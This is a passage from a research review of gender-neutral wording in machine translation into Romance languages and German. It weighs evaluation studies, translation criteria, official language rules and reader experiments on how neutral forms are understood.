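| Acceptable omission | He was an artist | C'était un artiste | C'était artiste |
| Rewording, correct gender | they are so excited (about girls) | están emocionadas | están entusiasmadas |
| Rewording, wrong gender | Mom became manager | venne messa a capo di | diventò capo di |
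| Rewording, no gender | I felt really good | Je me suis senti vraiment bien | Je me sentais vraiment bien |

The errors ranged from misspellings to gibberish. The one in the table means "Robert became fear and with John". In the omission, the labelled word was the article *un*. *Entusiasmadas* is a synonym of *emocionadas* with the same feminine ending, so it marks the girls' gender in the same way. The last row is the change of tense described earlier.

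The example of a wrong gender is debatable. The human translation has the feminine participle *messa* ("put" in charge), which the system replaced with "became head", using the masculine noun *capo*. But Italians often call a woman *capo* too, and no article or participle in the output marks her as a man, so another reader might have put it in the neutral group. Similarly, *C'était artiste* doesn't show the artist's gender, but it counts as an omission. The neutral group therefore doesn't contain every output that left gender unmarked.

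### Mostly verbs

Savoldi and colleagues report "a considerable amount" of neutral rewording from both systems. They found that adjectives and nouns seldom became neutral, and when they did, the system had usually chosen a synonym with the same form for both genders, such as Spanish *feliz* for *contento*. Verbs became neutral much more often, through a change of tense or aspect that avoided a gendered participle.

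Coverage was about 32% for verbs, the lowest for any part of speech. The researchers link this to the many alternative forms a verb can take. The other 68% includes errors and gendered synonyms as well as any neutral wording. The verb result is based mainly on French and Italian, because few of the labelled Spanish words are verbs.

The most common way to neutralise other words was to paraphrase with a verb. Savoldi's doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in automatic translation* (2023), gives the example "the more I drive, the scareder I get". The human Spanish translation describes the speaker with the adjective *asustado* or *asustada* ("scared"). The system wrote *más me asusta*, "the more it scares me", where the speaker is the object of the verb and no word has to agree with the speaker's gender. This is good Spanish and keeps the meaning. Without counts, it is unclear how many adjectives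 and nouns were replaced by verb phrases like this one and how many by epicene synonyms.

### What share of the output was neutral?

The 2022 paper and the thesis both show the five groups only as bars in a chart, with no percentage for the neutral group. The text does compare the two systems, which were trained on the same data. One divided words into single characters and the other into frequent groups of letters. The character-based system made fewer errors among the missing words and produced more alternatives that were acceptable, both neutral and correctly gendered.

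The linguists did not read the output of a third system, trained on about five times as much data. It reproduced more of the labelled words (59% in Italian and 72% in Spanish), which left fewer that it could have replaced with neutral wording. But errors might have accounted for fewer of the words it didn't reproduce, so its share of neutral wording could have been higher or lower.

An earlier check by some of the same researchers is no more exact. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) read 100 segments from each of three systems, in Italian and French. About a third of the out-of-coverage cases were mistranslations, such as *Quand j'ai été tuée* ("When I was killed") for "When I was a kid". The other two thirds were fluent and had the right meaning, but the researchers did not count gendered synonyms, such as *selezionata* ("selected")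 for *eletta* ("elected"), separately from wording with no gender marking.

The most recent manual check does allow an estimate. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on sentences in which people talk about themselves. SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot connect a speech component to a text translation model. The third, an older design, was trained only on speech translation data. One of the researchers read the out-of-coverage words in Italian and separated gendered words from paraphrases and epicene words. For example, the human translator rendered "to make sure" as *essere sicuro* ("to be sure"), with a masculine adjective, while SeamlessM4T used the verb *assicurarmi*, which doesn't mark gender.

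The paper's figures for this check don't agree with each other. In the text, Fucci and colleagues report that 64.64% of the older system's missing words were gendered, which leaves 35.36% that were not. But adding the gendered words that the reader had found raised coverage from about 55% to 71%, so gendered words made up only 16 of the missing 45 points, or about 35%.

| System | Missing words without gender, from the text | Missing words without gender, from the coverage scores |
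|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 52% | 65% |
| ZeroSwot | 57% | 60% |
| Older design | 35% | 65% |

The newer systems avoided gender much more often than the older one in the first set of figures, but there was little difference in the second, so the study doesn't show whether newer designs neutralise more. The share without gender is between 16% and 29% when measured against all the labelled words instead of just the missing ones, depending on the system and on which figures are right.

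Even that range overstates how often systems produce good neutral wording, because the group includes some incorrect paraphrases. It also applies only to words about the speaker. A sentence about "the teachers" or "a doctor" needs a neutral noun, and nouns seldom became neutral in the 2022 check.

All three studies started from words that a human translator had gendered. If the translator had chosen neutral wording, there was no gendered word to label, so the study could not record whether the system was also neutral. The percentages therefore show how often a system was neutral where the human translator was not, rather than how often it was neutral overall.

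### Neutral nouns in German

The figures for written translation into German are more precise and lower. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) collected 115 English nouns for people, including jobs and general words such as "donor". They gave each noun, without context, to eight systems, including Google Translate, DeepL, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models. A researcher with experience in translation and gender-fair German then labelled every output by hand.

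| Test | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Single nouns, singular | 93–96% | 0–2% |
| Single nouns, plural | not stated in the text | 4–8% |
| Plural nouns in passages | about 85% | about 15% |

The passages came from Wikipedia and speeches in the European Parliament, and none of them made clear the gender of the people mentioned. For this test, Lardelli and colleagues used only DeepL and GPT-3.5, the two systems that had produced the most non-masculine forms, so 15% is probably above average for the systems of the time. GPT-3.5 used a neutral form in 26 of the 215 parliamentary passages (12%). Forms with a gender star, such as *Berater\*innen* ("counsellors"), appeared in about 1% of cases.

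The higher rate may be due to which nouns appeared in each source rather than to context. Each source contained only about 80 of the nouns, and the rate depends heavily on which ones. Nearly every system translated "newcomer" as *Neuling*, a masculine noun that German speakers use for people of any gender. "Practitioners" often became *Praktizierende*, an ordinary plural with one form for all genders, while the singular has the gendered pair *Praktiker* and *Praktikerin*. The systems also translated "travellers", "respondents" and "relatives" neutrally because German has common neutral words for them. For nouns whose usual German translation is masculine, the systems almost always used the masculine.

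Results for German and the Romance languages are hard to compare directly because the German test counted nouns, while the speech studies counted every kind of gendered word, including verbs, which the systems neutralised most. Verbs hardly ever mark gender in German, so a system translating into German can only neutralise by changing the noun or the words around it. The French and Italian systems also seldom did this.

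### Competence or accident?

A system may write *Je me sentais vraiment bien* because the source doesn't give the speaker's gender, or because French speakers often use the imperfect for feelings, which makes the neutral wording a side effect. If the system is responding to the missing information, it should use neutral wording more often when the source leaves gender open than when the source settles it. If the neutral wording is a side effect, a gender cue should make little difference.

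The evidence so far mostly supports the side-effect explanation. In the 2020 study, all three systems translated a sentence about a skiing accident that paralysed the speaker with *mi paralizzò* ("it paralysed me"), where the human translation had the feminine *paralizzata*. Two of these systems were built to use the speaker's gender and had the information that she was a woman. Avoiding gender was therefore unnecessary, but they produced the same neutral wording as the system without that information.

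The coverage figures also suggest that systems don't often reword sentences to avoid gender. Gaido and colleagues trained separate versions of their system for male and female speakers. In Italian, this raised gender accuracy from 56% to 87%, but coverage only from 56% to 58%. In French, accuracy rose by a similar amount and coverage went from 62.0% to 62.4%. If the original system had been rewording sentences because it didn't know the speaker's gender, supplying the gender should have restored many of the gendered words and raised coverage more. This test is indirect, since errors and gendered synonyms also affect coverage, and the original system could sometimes detect the speaker's gender from the voice.

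Systems also translate one word neutrally and then mark gender on the next. Fucci and colleagues quote a man describing "getting involved with the space community, really involved with NASA". The older system translated the first "involved" with the French infinitive *m'impliquer*, which has no gender, and the second with the feminine participle *impliquée*, where a man would need the masculine *impliqué*. A translator trying to hide the speaker's gender would have avoided marking it both times, so the neutral verb looks like an ordinary choice of phrasing that had no influence on what came later.

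The character-based system's higher rate of neutral wording also fits this explanation. It produced acceptable alternatives more often, both gendered and neutral. In a related experiment in the thesis, Savoldi found that character-based systems also used a slightly more varied vocabulary than systems working with groups of letters. A system that varies its wording more will sometimes produce a neutral phrase by chance.

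In the 2022 check, a rewording counted as neutral only if it kept the meaning, so the systems clearly have the vocabulary and grammar to write neutral sentences. That ability matters for whether they can follow an instruction to avoid gender. But these studies don't show that the systems can recognise, unprompted, when neutral wording is needed.

These studies also all cover older systems. Current language models may behave differently, although Rescigno and colleagues still found a masculine default in 2026.

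A better test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in a gender cue, such as "The doctor left after a long shift" and "The doctor left after her long shift". French can translate "left" with the gendered *est parti* or *est partie*, or with another verb that avoids the gendered participle. A researcher would count how often each version was translated neutrally. If a system neutralised 20% of both versions, the missing cue would not explain the neutral wording. A much higher rate for the version without "her" would show that the system responds to the cue. A translation should count as neutral only if the whole sentence is neutral, because a masculine article before "doctor" would still mark gender.

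Much of the data needed to measure how often systems choose neutral wording, with and without gender cues, already exists. The dialogue test suite by Dawkins and colleagues covers translation into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, and only some of its lines make the speaker's gender clear. A dictionary search labels each translated adjective as masculine, feminine or neutral, and the researchers released these labels. Their own analysis uses only the masculine and feminine ones, so it leaves the frequency of neutral wording open.

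Anyone who does that count will first have to split up the neutral label, because it covers double endings such as Spanish *o/a* and English adjectives left untranslated, as well as the neutral solutions described earlier. An untranslated adjective also avoids marking the speaker's gender, but it doesn't show whether the system can write neutral Spanish.

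## When is a neutral translation the right one?

A neutral translation is right when the English source gives no sound basis for stating a person's gender. When the source makes the gender clear, a neutral translation leaves out something the author wrote. In 2023, Piergentili and colleagues turned this idea into three criteria for translation systems, and Piergentili's 2026 thesis keeps them with nearly the same examples.

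| Criterion | English | Italian that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave gender out when the source doesn't support it | We train nurses to do it | Formiamo il personale infermieristico a farlo |
| Express gender when the source does | The founder herself abandoned the project | La fondatrice stessa ha abbandonato il progetto |
| Don't carry masculine generics over | Earth was pristine before men appeared | La Terra era incontaminata prima della comparsa degli esseri umani |

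### Leaving gender out

The usual Italian translation of "nurses" is *le infermiere*, which makes all of them women because of a stereotype. *Il personale infermieristico* ("the nursing staff") avoids that. According to Piergentili, marking a gender that the source doesn't support can also misgender a particular person, exclude women and non-binary people from a group, or treat men as the standard human being.

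The thesis illustrates the misgendering of a particular person with the sentence "I refuse to give up on a single student in my class". The thesis's neutral translation replaces *un solo studente* with *qualsiasi studente* ("any student"). This removes the masculine article, but many readers would still take *studente* as masculine because most Italians call a female student *studentessa*. *Anche una sola persona della mia classe* ("even a single person in my class") would be safer.

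The example of men as the standard is the sentence "Vehicles may only proceed at walking pace". In Italian, "at walking pace" is *a passo d'uomo*, literally "at man's pace". Piergentili proposes *a passo di persona* instead. This seems a much weaker case for rewording.

A translator of traffic rules has good reason to keep *a passo d'uomo*. Italian drivers know the phrase from road signs, and using it does not risk misgendering any individual. The neutral replacement is not a set phrase.

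### Keeping gender in

"The founder herself" needs the feminine *la fondatrice*, because a neutral version would hide that the founder is a woman. Under the criteria, gender cues include pronouns, titles, known facts about the speaker, and nouns such as "wife" or "boy".

Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) reached a similar rule in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* for a different task, AI summaries of meetings in 42 languages and dialects. They count it as misgendering when a system uses the wrong gender or uses neutral language for someone whose gendered pronouns are known. A trans woman who has told her colleagues that she uses "she" might well read a summary that avoids every feminine form as a refusal to accept her pronouns.

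Piergentili and colleagues don't accept names as cues to gender. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and even a name that nearly always belongs to women doesn't establish a person's gender. Mistakes from relying on names would fall on people whose names don't match their gender, who are probably misgendered often already. That is a reason not to infer that Maria is a woman, even though the name is very good evidence.

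The rule still allows translators to use known facts about a person. A translator can call Angela Merkel *l'ex cancelliera* ("the former chancellor", feminine) because her gender is public knowledge, regardless of her first name. For an unknown Maria in a single sentence, neutral wording usually has little downside. In a long profile of the same person, avoiding gender on every page would be conspicuous, and the translator would do better to find out Maria's gender.

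### "Men", "fishermen" and "freshman"

Some English words, such as "men", refer to gender in some sentences but not in others. In "It affects one to two percent of the population, more commonly men", the word means males. A neutral translation would lose the comparison with the rest of the population, so *uomini* is right. In "Earth was pristine before men appeared", the word means humanity, since readers wouldn't assume that women had appeared earlier. Italian *uomini* has the same two senses, so readers would understand it here too, but *esseri umani* ("human beings") conveys the intended meaning without repeating the masculine generic.

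It often helps to check whether the sentence still makes sense with "and women" added. The sentence about the Earth keeps its meaning with "before men and women appeared", but the medical sentence becomes absurd with "more commonly men and women".

"Fishermen" is less clear, because the crew may be all male or mixed. One of Piergentili's examples begins "The fishermen were so upset about not having enough fish to catch", and nothing in it shows which. In such cases, neutral wording is the safer choice under the criteria, such as *le persone che pescavano* ("the people who were fishing"). This is vague but still true if the crew was all male, whereas *i pescatori* could lead readers to overlook any women who were there.

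Piergentili is too optimistic in arguing that neutral wording avoids the possible masculine generic without compromising the content. As discussed earlier, "people who were fishing" may include hobbyists, and gender may matter in a story about the lives of men at sea. Neutral wording is safer because its likely errors do less harm.

The criteria make an exception for people talking about themselves, on the assumption that speakers choose words that suit their own identity. The example is "Now when I was a freshman in college, I took my first biology class", which both the 2023 paper and the thesis translate with the masculine *uno studente al primo anno*. The principle is reasonable, but the example is poor because American women routinely call themselves freshmen, so the word shows very little about the speaker's gender. A system applying this exception would use masculine forms for many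 of these women.

Italian can easily avoid marking gender here with the fixed-gender noun *matricola* ("first-year student"). *Quando ero matricola all'università* is natural and doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. "Actor" raises the same problem, since many women use it for themselves. A masculine-looking word in the first person should count as a cue to the speaker's gender only if women seldom use it about themselves, as with "I'm a family man".

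### When the cue is in another sentence

In an example from Piergentili and colleagues, one sentence describes a man talking with "a young man", and the next is "Only later I realized that this person was a professor." The second sentence alone doesn't show the professor's gender, but both people in the first are male, so *un professore* is correct whichever of them is the professor.

The speaker's gender is still unknown, however. A common translation of "I realized" is *mi sono reso conto* for a man and *mi sono resa conto* for a woman. *Ho capito* doesn't mark gender, so *Solo più tardi ho capito che era un professore* ("Only later did I understand that he was a professor") correctly leaves the speaker's gender open and marks the professor as a man. The criteria must therefore apply to each person separately, and a good translation can be neutral about one and gendered about another.

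A system that translates one sentence at a time can't find a gender cue in another sentence. Large language models can read much longer passages, but they still have to use the relevant part. Piergentili cites an experiment by Basta and colleagues in which an older system received the previous sentence and information about the speaker. Its accuracy in choosing between masculine and feminine on WinoMT rose by a modest 5%. The experiment did not test how well the system could decide whether to mark gender at all.

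If a user pastes in only the second sentence, neutral wording is the best a system can do. *Questa persona insegnava all'università* ("this person taught at a university") is a little less exact than "was a professor", but it wouldn't contradict the rest of the text.

### Women and paired forms

Many people who object to masculine generics want women to be more visible, and neutral wording doesn't necessarily achieve that. *I professori e le professoresse* makes it explicit that some of the professors are women. Readers of *il personale docente* ("the teaching staff") may still imagine men, in which case the rewording has changed little. This is a good reason for Italian guidelines to recommend feminine titles and paired forms, as many do.

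The objection that pairs leave out non-binary people is fair, but it doesn't show that neutral wording makes women any more visible.

A pair of masculine and feminine forms can also add information that the source doesn't contain. If "The judges disagreed" refers to three particular judges, *i giudici e le giudici* indicates that the panel included both men and women. The English doesn't, so the pair is as unsupported as an all-feminine version would be. This is hardly a problem with "citizens" in a law, because a country's citizens certainly include men and women. Pairs therefore suit large, general groups, especially in texts meant to encourage women to apply or take part, while neutral wording is better for a few particular people.

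### Non-binary people and explicit forms

Neutral wording doesn't exclude non-binary people, but Piergentili notes that scholars have classed it as "indirect" non-binary language because it conceals gender instead of representing non-binary identities. Someone who calls themselves *unə scienziatə* is openly stating who they are. *Una persona che fa ricerca* ("a person who does research") removes that statement and could equally describe a man whose gender the writer didn't know.

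Piergentili says neutral wording serves to prevent unsupported assumptions about gender, while neomorphemes serve to make non-binary people visible. This works as a general policy, but it doesn't determine how to translate a particular English sentence.

The listed cues are all masculine or feminine. English "they" can refer to a non-binary person or to someone whose gender is unknown, and the criteria give no separate rules for the two cases. If a translation should express gender when the source does, it should keep the information that someone is non-binary. The translator can do so in standard Italian with *una persona non binaria*. A neomorpheme is a good choice if the person is known to use one, but otherwise a system would have to guess which of the competing Italian sets to use.

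### Is the masculine already neutral?

Some speakers see no need for neutral wording. Participants in the survey by Sitaram and colleagues reported that people commonly use the masculine plural as a neutral form. Defenders of this usage argue that grammatical gender is separate from a person's gender. They reason that *persona* ("person") is feminine even for a man, so *cittadini* ("citizens") can be masculine for a group that includes women.

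Critics reply that *persona* has no masculine partner, while *cittadini* contrasts with the feminine *cittadine*. But a word can contrast with another and still include it: "day" is the opposite of "night", yet a seven-day holiday includes the nights. The dispute depends on how readers understand the masculine in practice, which grammar alone can't settle. The experiments mentioned earlier suggest that the masculine makes readers think of men.

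The defence of the masculine generic is more convincing for groups than for individuals. If "The doctor called me back" becomes *Il dottore mi ha richiamato*, most readers will picture a man, and the convention of using masculine forms for mixed groups is little help if the doctor was a woman. The participle *richiamato* may also mark the speaker as male. Even someone who accepts the masculine generic in "the citizens" has a reason to want neutral wording here.

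If the masculine really is neutral for groups, rewording it is unnecessary but not inaccurate. The remaining objection is that rewording makes the text longer or less natural. Piergentili accepts that wordy versions may suit institutional documents better than conversation, where some speakers might prefer the natural phrasing of a gendered translation. The criteria don't specify how much awkwardness is acceptable, so the translator or system designer has to decide.

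### Objections from speakers

Sitaram and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with a style guide for inclusive writing from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. Agreement was lower in Hebrew (3.4), in the German of Germany and Switzerland (3.7 and 3.8) and in Croatian (3.9). The samples were small, and 76% of the participants had training in linguistics, so the scores may not reflect wider opinion.

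The participants' two main complaints about the language itself were that inclusive forms produce badly formed sentences and make reading harder. Others expected a political backlash. A Croatian speaker compared the effort to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson" and predicted that even a perfect linguistic solution would make some people angry. Sitaram and colleagues also mention critics who see such changes as political correctness or Western imperialism.

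Much of this criticism concerns new forms. The German speakers disagreed mainly about the asterisk, which some supported and others rejected as non-standard. The researchers therefore recommended that systems use it sparingly, and only if the user already has. Greek and Ukrainian speakers said that passives and generic terms were becoming more popular than masculine-only wording. Standard rewording avoids the complaint about grammar, but it can still be cumbersome, and people who object to the political aim may object to gender-neutral wording in any form.

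### What official bodies recommend or forbid

News reports often call symbols, paired forms and standard rewording "gender-neutral language", although a rule against one need not affect the others. For example, *Germany bans gender-neutral language in foreign ministry* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, has told officials to stop using the gender asterisk, as in *Bürger\*innen* ("citizens"). The decision dates from 2025, and in November 2026 *Der Spiegel* revealed that the ministry was using AI to find and remove asterisks. The bdnews24 report mentions no rule against ordinary neutral words such as *Studierende* ("students").

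Wadephul wants his officials to concentrate on conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran. Conservatives see the asterisk as a sign of "wokeism", while supporters value it as recognition of transgender and non-binary people. Agnieszka Brugger, a deputy leader of the Green parliamentary group, criticised the effort the foreign ministry spends on monitoring the ban, according to *Grünen-Politikerin kritisiert Wadephuls Gender-Verbot* (2026). Practices differ between ministries, and a *Spiegel* survey, summarised in *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026), found a strictly monitored ban only at the foreign ministry.

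The city of Cottbus, in eastern Germany, went further in June 2026 but explicitly allowed neutral wording. Ellerton (2026) reports in *Cottbus Mayor Aims to End an Absolute Gender Ban* that the council voted to forbid the gender star, colon and underscore in official texts. Writers must use the masculine generic or neutral umbrella terms instead. This seems to rule out pairs such as *Bürgerinnen und Bürger*, even though they are standard German. The motion's supporters want official language to follow the spelling rules and be easy for everyone to read. The mayor, Tobias Schick, objects that the rules also cover volunteers, and says he has no authority to dictate how they speak or write.

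*Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung* (Lembke, 2026), a legal opinion for an association of university equality officers, calls such language bans at universities unconstitutional. *Rechtliche Einschätzung staatlicher „Genderverbote“* (2024) had already described bans on the star, colon and underscore in state institutions as problematic, because Germany's constitution requires public bodies to act without discrimination. The 2024 assessment concerns special characters, so it doesn't show that an institution must use them where a standard neutral word would do.

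Some language authorities also discourage new, non-standard forms. Sitaram and colleagues cite such guidance from the Real Academia Española for Spanish (2018), Quebec's French-language office (2021) and the council for German spelling (2023). However, the editors of Sprachreport (2026), the magazine of the Leibniz Institute for the German Language, support gender-fair language and let its authors decide which form to use.

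Neutral wording was already common in everyday administration before the latest bans. Müller-Spitzer and Ochs (2023) examined the pages about registering a change of address on 42 German-language city websites. Neutral wording was the most common choice in 23 cities, and gender symbols were the most common in only four (Cologne, Graz, Linz and Meran). Cologne used the star even in singular phrases with articles, such as *des\*der Wohnungsgeber\*in* ("of the landlord"). Many cities mixed approaches, and some that used symbols also used the masculine generic.

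## How do readers and translators take neutral wording?

Neutral wording makes readers think of women more often than the masculine does, but less often than a pair such as *Politikerinnen und Politiker* ("female and male politicians"). German readers find it about as easy to understand as the masculine. In a survey on Italian translations, 79% of the answers rated the neutral version as good as the gendered one or better. Translators find that new pronouns and endings take the most effort, and many like to mix neutral wording with inclusive symbols.

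### Who comes to mind after a masculine form

One common test of the masculine generic uses pairs of sentences. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* describes a much-cited experiment by Gygax and colleagues in which the first sentence was about social workers walking through a station. The second said that several of "the women" or "the men" weren't wearing a coat, and participants judged whether it made sense after the first. In German and French, where the word for "social workers" was masculine, participants accepted "the men" more often and more quickly. If they had understood the masculine as including everyone, they should have accepted "the women" just as often and as quickly.

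There is less evidence for Italian, but it points the same way. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* cites a study in German and Italian in which people imagined a higher percentage of men in a profession after the masculine form alone than after a masculine-feminine pair. A few experiments on masculine generics found no male bias, and *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* lists two of them.

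Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, tested neutral wording alongside the masculine in a much larger sample. Twelve research groups recruited 2,697 German speakers, told them the study was about media knowledge, and asked them to name three famous people in each of six fields, such as politics, sport and music. The researchers then counted how many of the people named were women. The questions differed only in wording, using the masculine *Politiker*, a pair of masculine and feminine forms, a gender star, a capital I in the middle of the word (*PolitikerInnen*), or a neutral phrase such as "persons in the domain of politics".

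| Wording of the question | Women named by female participants | Women named by male participants |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Neutral | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Pair | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Gender star | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Capital I | 9.3 | 6.9 |

The figures are averages out of a possible 18 names. Participants named 19% more women after the neutral question than after the masculine one, and about 41% more after the pair, so neutral wording had roughly half the effect of the pair. In the four fields that an earlier German study used, the difference between the pair and the masculine was 0.51 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. The capital I looks the most effective, but 8% of the people who saw it named only women, mostly because they thought the question asked for women.

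Even after the neutral question, participants named mostly men. This may have little to do with language, because they believed that men were more prominent than women in every field except singing. Someone who thinks most famous athletes are men will probably name men even if the question is neutral.

Brohmer and colleagues describe neutral forms as "only slightly better" than the masculine, and one of their extra analyses seems to support this. When they excluded 127 people who had named only men or only women, the difference between the neutral and masculine questions was no longer statistically significant. But this exclusion removes many of the people whom neutral wording helps. After the masculine question, 12% of participants named no women, compared with under 2% after the neutral one. Most of those who named no women said they had understood the question as being about men. A reader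 who makes the same mistake with *i politici* in an Italian translation has misunderstood the text, and neutral wording could prevent that.

The researchers didn't find that the effect of inclusive wording depended on participants' politics or on whether they liked such language, but they say their sample was too small to rule this out.

### Why neutral words can still suggest men

Famous people are a difficult test because so many of the best-known are men. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, avoided this problem by choosing 22 French epicene nouns, such as *élève* ("pupil"), that students had rated as about equally likely to refer to a man or a woman. All the nouns began with a vowel, so the article *l'* didn't mark gender either.

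In the first experiment, 47 psychology students read sentences such as *L'élève commençait à réviser* ("The pupil began to revise"). The next sentence began with "he" or "she", and the students pressed a key to show whether it made sense. A second experiment, with 70 students, compared *l'élève* with *un·e élève*, where the dot joins the masculine and feminine articles.

| First sentence | "He" follows | "She" follows |
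|---|---|---|
| L'élève (first experiment) | 1,468 ms, 91% correct | 1,594 ms, 84% correct |
| L'élève (second experiment) | 1,394 ms, 92% correct | 1,575 ms, 84% correct |
| Un·e élève (second experiment) | 1,446 ms, 90% correct | 1,467 ms, 86% correct |

After the epicene noun, students took longer to accept "she" and wrongly rejected it more often. The double article nearly eliminated the difference in time. The gap in errors also narrowed, but too little to rule out chance.

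These results show that epicene nouns leave some male bias, but they don't show how epicene nouns compare with masculine forms, because the researchers didn't test *un élève*. The students also accepted "she" in 84% of cases, so the neutral noun hardly prevented them from imagining a girl. Of the 117 participants, 108 were women, which makes it hard to generalise the results to other readers.

Other French studies have found neutral wording more effective. Spinelli and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which neutral wording greatly reduced the male bias of masculine plurals. Tibblin and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in a group and got averages of 49 to 50% for every inclusive form they tested. Spinelli and colleagues suggest that participants in some of these studies may have guessed the purpose and adjusted their answers. Or readers may first think of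 a man, then correct themselves when a question makes them think about gender. Someone reading a translated news story isn't asked such a question, so the timed task is probably closer to ordinary reading.

The remaining bias has at least two possible causes. French speakers often use epicene nouns with a masculine article, as in *un enfant* ("a child"), and readers may carry over the masculine association when the article is hidden. Readers may also think of men as typical people. Spinelli and colleagues quote an anthropologist who wrote that "the entire village" left by canoe and that only the women and children stayed behind. The anthropologist used the collective noun *le village* to mean the men.

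*The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review, reports a male bias in how people interpret English words such as "the applicant" and even the genderless pronouns of Finnish and Turkish, so grammar can't explain all of the bias. A translator who writes neutral Italian can avoid adding to it but can't be expected to remove it.

The choice of neutral noun may matter, though. In a French experiment by Brauer and Landry, people asked to imagine a typical member of a profession described more women when the instructions used *personne* ("person"), which is grammatically feminine, than when they used the masculine *individu* ("individual"). If Italian readers react the same way, *persona* would be a better choice than *individuo*. Neither Brohmer's nor Spinelli's team tested collective nouns such as *personale docente* ("teaching staff") separately, so their results provide little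 evidence about those.

Pairs are better for making readers think of women, but they can still be wrong when the text refers to a few particular people whose gender is unknown.

### What people preferred in Italian

The experiments above used text written directly in German or French. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023) describes a survey about translations, which researchers ran online in April 2023. They wanted to check that neutral translations were acceptable before building GeNTE, a test set for gender-neutral translation from English to Italian.

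The study used 98 responses from adults with very good Italian and good English. Each respondent saw seven English sentences from European Union documents, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation. Respondents could prefer either translation or call the two equally good.

| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Neutral translation preferred | 42.5% |
| Both equally good | 36.5% |
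| Gendered translation preferred | 21% |

The respondents were not typical Italian readers. The researchers recruited them through emails and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to relevant groups. Most had a master's degree, the largest age group was 24 to 35, and about 57 were women and 34 men. The researchers suspect that support for inclusive language influenced the answers more than the quality of the Italian did. They don't see the sample as a limitation, because they wanted the views of people interested in the topic. That makes sense for designing a test set, but it means the 79% isn't a reliable estimate of public opinion.

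Preferences varied by sentence. One of the strongest preferences for neutral wording was for a sentence whose gendered translation used the masculine by default. Respondents mostly accepted longer versions that changed the sentence structure. They were less keen on versions that stayed close to the original wording but lost some of its meaning or changed its tone. When asked directly, they also seemed willing to accept longer text for neutrality. This suggests that a translator should rephrase the sentence if the nearest neutral synonym isn't accurate enough.

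Showing the two translations side by side also made the gender difference easy to notice. Someone who reads only the neutral version may not notice that the translator avoided marking gender, or may just find a phrase slightly odd. The survey can't show how often either happens.

### Is neutral wording harder to understand?

Critics often say that inclusive language makes texts harder to read. *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures* (Friedrich and Krenz, 2025) collects results from German experiments that compared inclusive forms with masculine ones. The table gives the differences in comprehension, measured in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the inclusive text was harder to understand.

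| Form | Range of results |
|---|---|
| Neutral words | −0.21 to 0.22 |
| Pairs | −0.27 to 0.19 |
| Gender star, plural | −0.49 to 0.38 |
| Slash, as in *Lehrer/innen* ("teachers") | −0.72 to −0.59 |
| Gender star, singular | −1.16 to −0.56 |

Only three results cover neutral words, and none is statistically significant. Several of the experiments in the collection were too small to detect a slight effect, so neutral words could still be a little harder. In written texts, the largest effects are for slashes and for the star in the singular, where articles and adjectives may need symbols too. One experiment with adults also found a large effect (−0.79) in spoken news reports, where a short pause before the feminine ending replaces the star. If an objection to inclusive language is based on these forms, it doesn't apply to an ordinary word such as *Lehrkräfte* ("teaching staff").

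Most of the researchers asked readers how clear a text was, which doesn't test what they understood. Two experiments also tracked eye movements. Readers were slower on the first inclusive passages than on masculine ones but soon read both at the same speed.

An earlier review in *The Influence of the Gender Asterisk (“Gendersternchen”) on Comprehensibility and Interest* concluded that readers tended to rate inclusive texts as less pleasing. But of the seven experiments that Friedrich and Krenz list on this point, five found no significant difference, and one of the other two met only a looser standard of significance. These comparisons cover inclusive language in general, so they don't show whether neutral wording in particular lowers ratings.

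All of this research is on German. Many Italian sentences need a bigger change than replacing one noun with another. German readers' ease with *Lehrkräfte* is therefore weak evidence of how Italian readers cope with *chi fa politica* ("those who engage in politics") in the middle of a long sentence.

### How much work it is for translators

Lardelli and Gromann (2023), in *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, watched six professional translators correct machine translations from English to German. Each translator edited three texts, using neutral rewording in one, inclusive characters such as the gender star in another, and a neosystem in the third. A neosystem is a new set of pronouns and endings, in effect an additional grammatical gender. Time and mental effort varied clearly between translators and between approaches.

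In a larger study, *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (Lardelli, 2026), twelve language professionals either translated texts themselves or corrected machine translations. Correcting was generally faster. Neosystems required more activity on screen and felt like more effort, and participants used them less successfully. The participants clearly preferred to combine neutral wording with inclusive characters. Lardelli studied how easily and successfully people applied each approach, but not whether the neutral versions were accurate or pleasant to read.

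Professional writers also mix approaches. In *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, Lardelli and Gromann examined German and Italian news articles about the singer Demi Lovato, who had come out as non-binary. The articles combined neutral and inclusive forms, and no single approach dominated in either language. Many also misgendered Lovato, especially in Italian.

Some research on acceptance didn't include ordinary neutral wording. Balducci Paolucci, Lardelli and Gromann (2023), in *Gender-Fair Language in Translation*, asked ten translators to choose the best and worst of four German versions of several short texts, and to rate them from −4 to 4. Two versions used a colon, as in *Pira:tin* ("pirate"), and averaged just over 2. The other two used neosystems and averaged −1 and about −2. Even when translators chose a colon version as the best, they gave it only about 3 out of 5 for readability.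 The low readability scores suggest there was room for a better option, and plain rewording might have been one.

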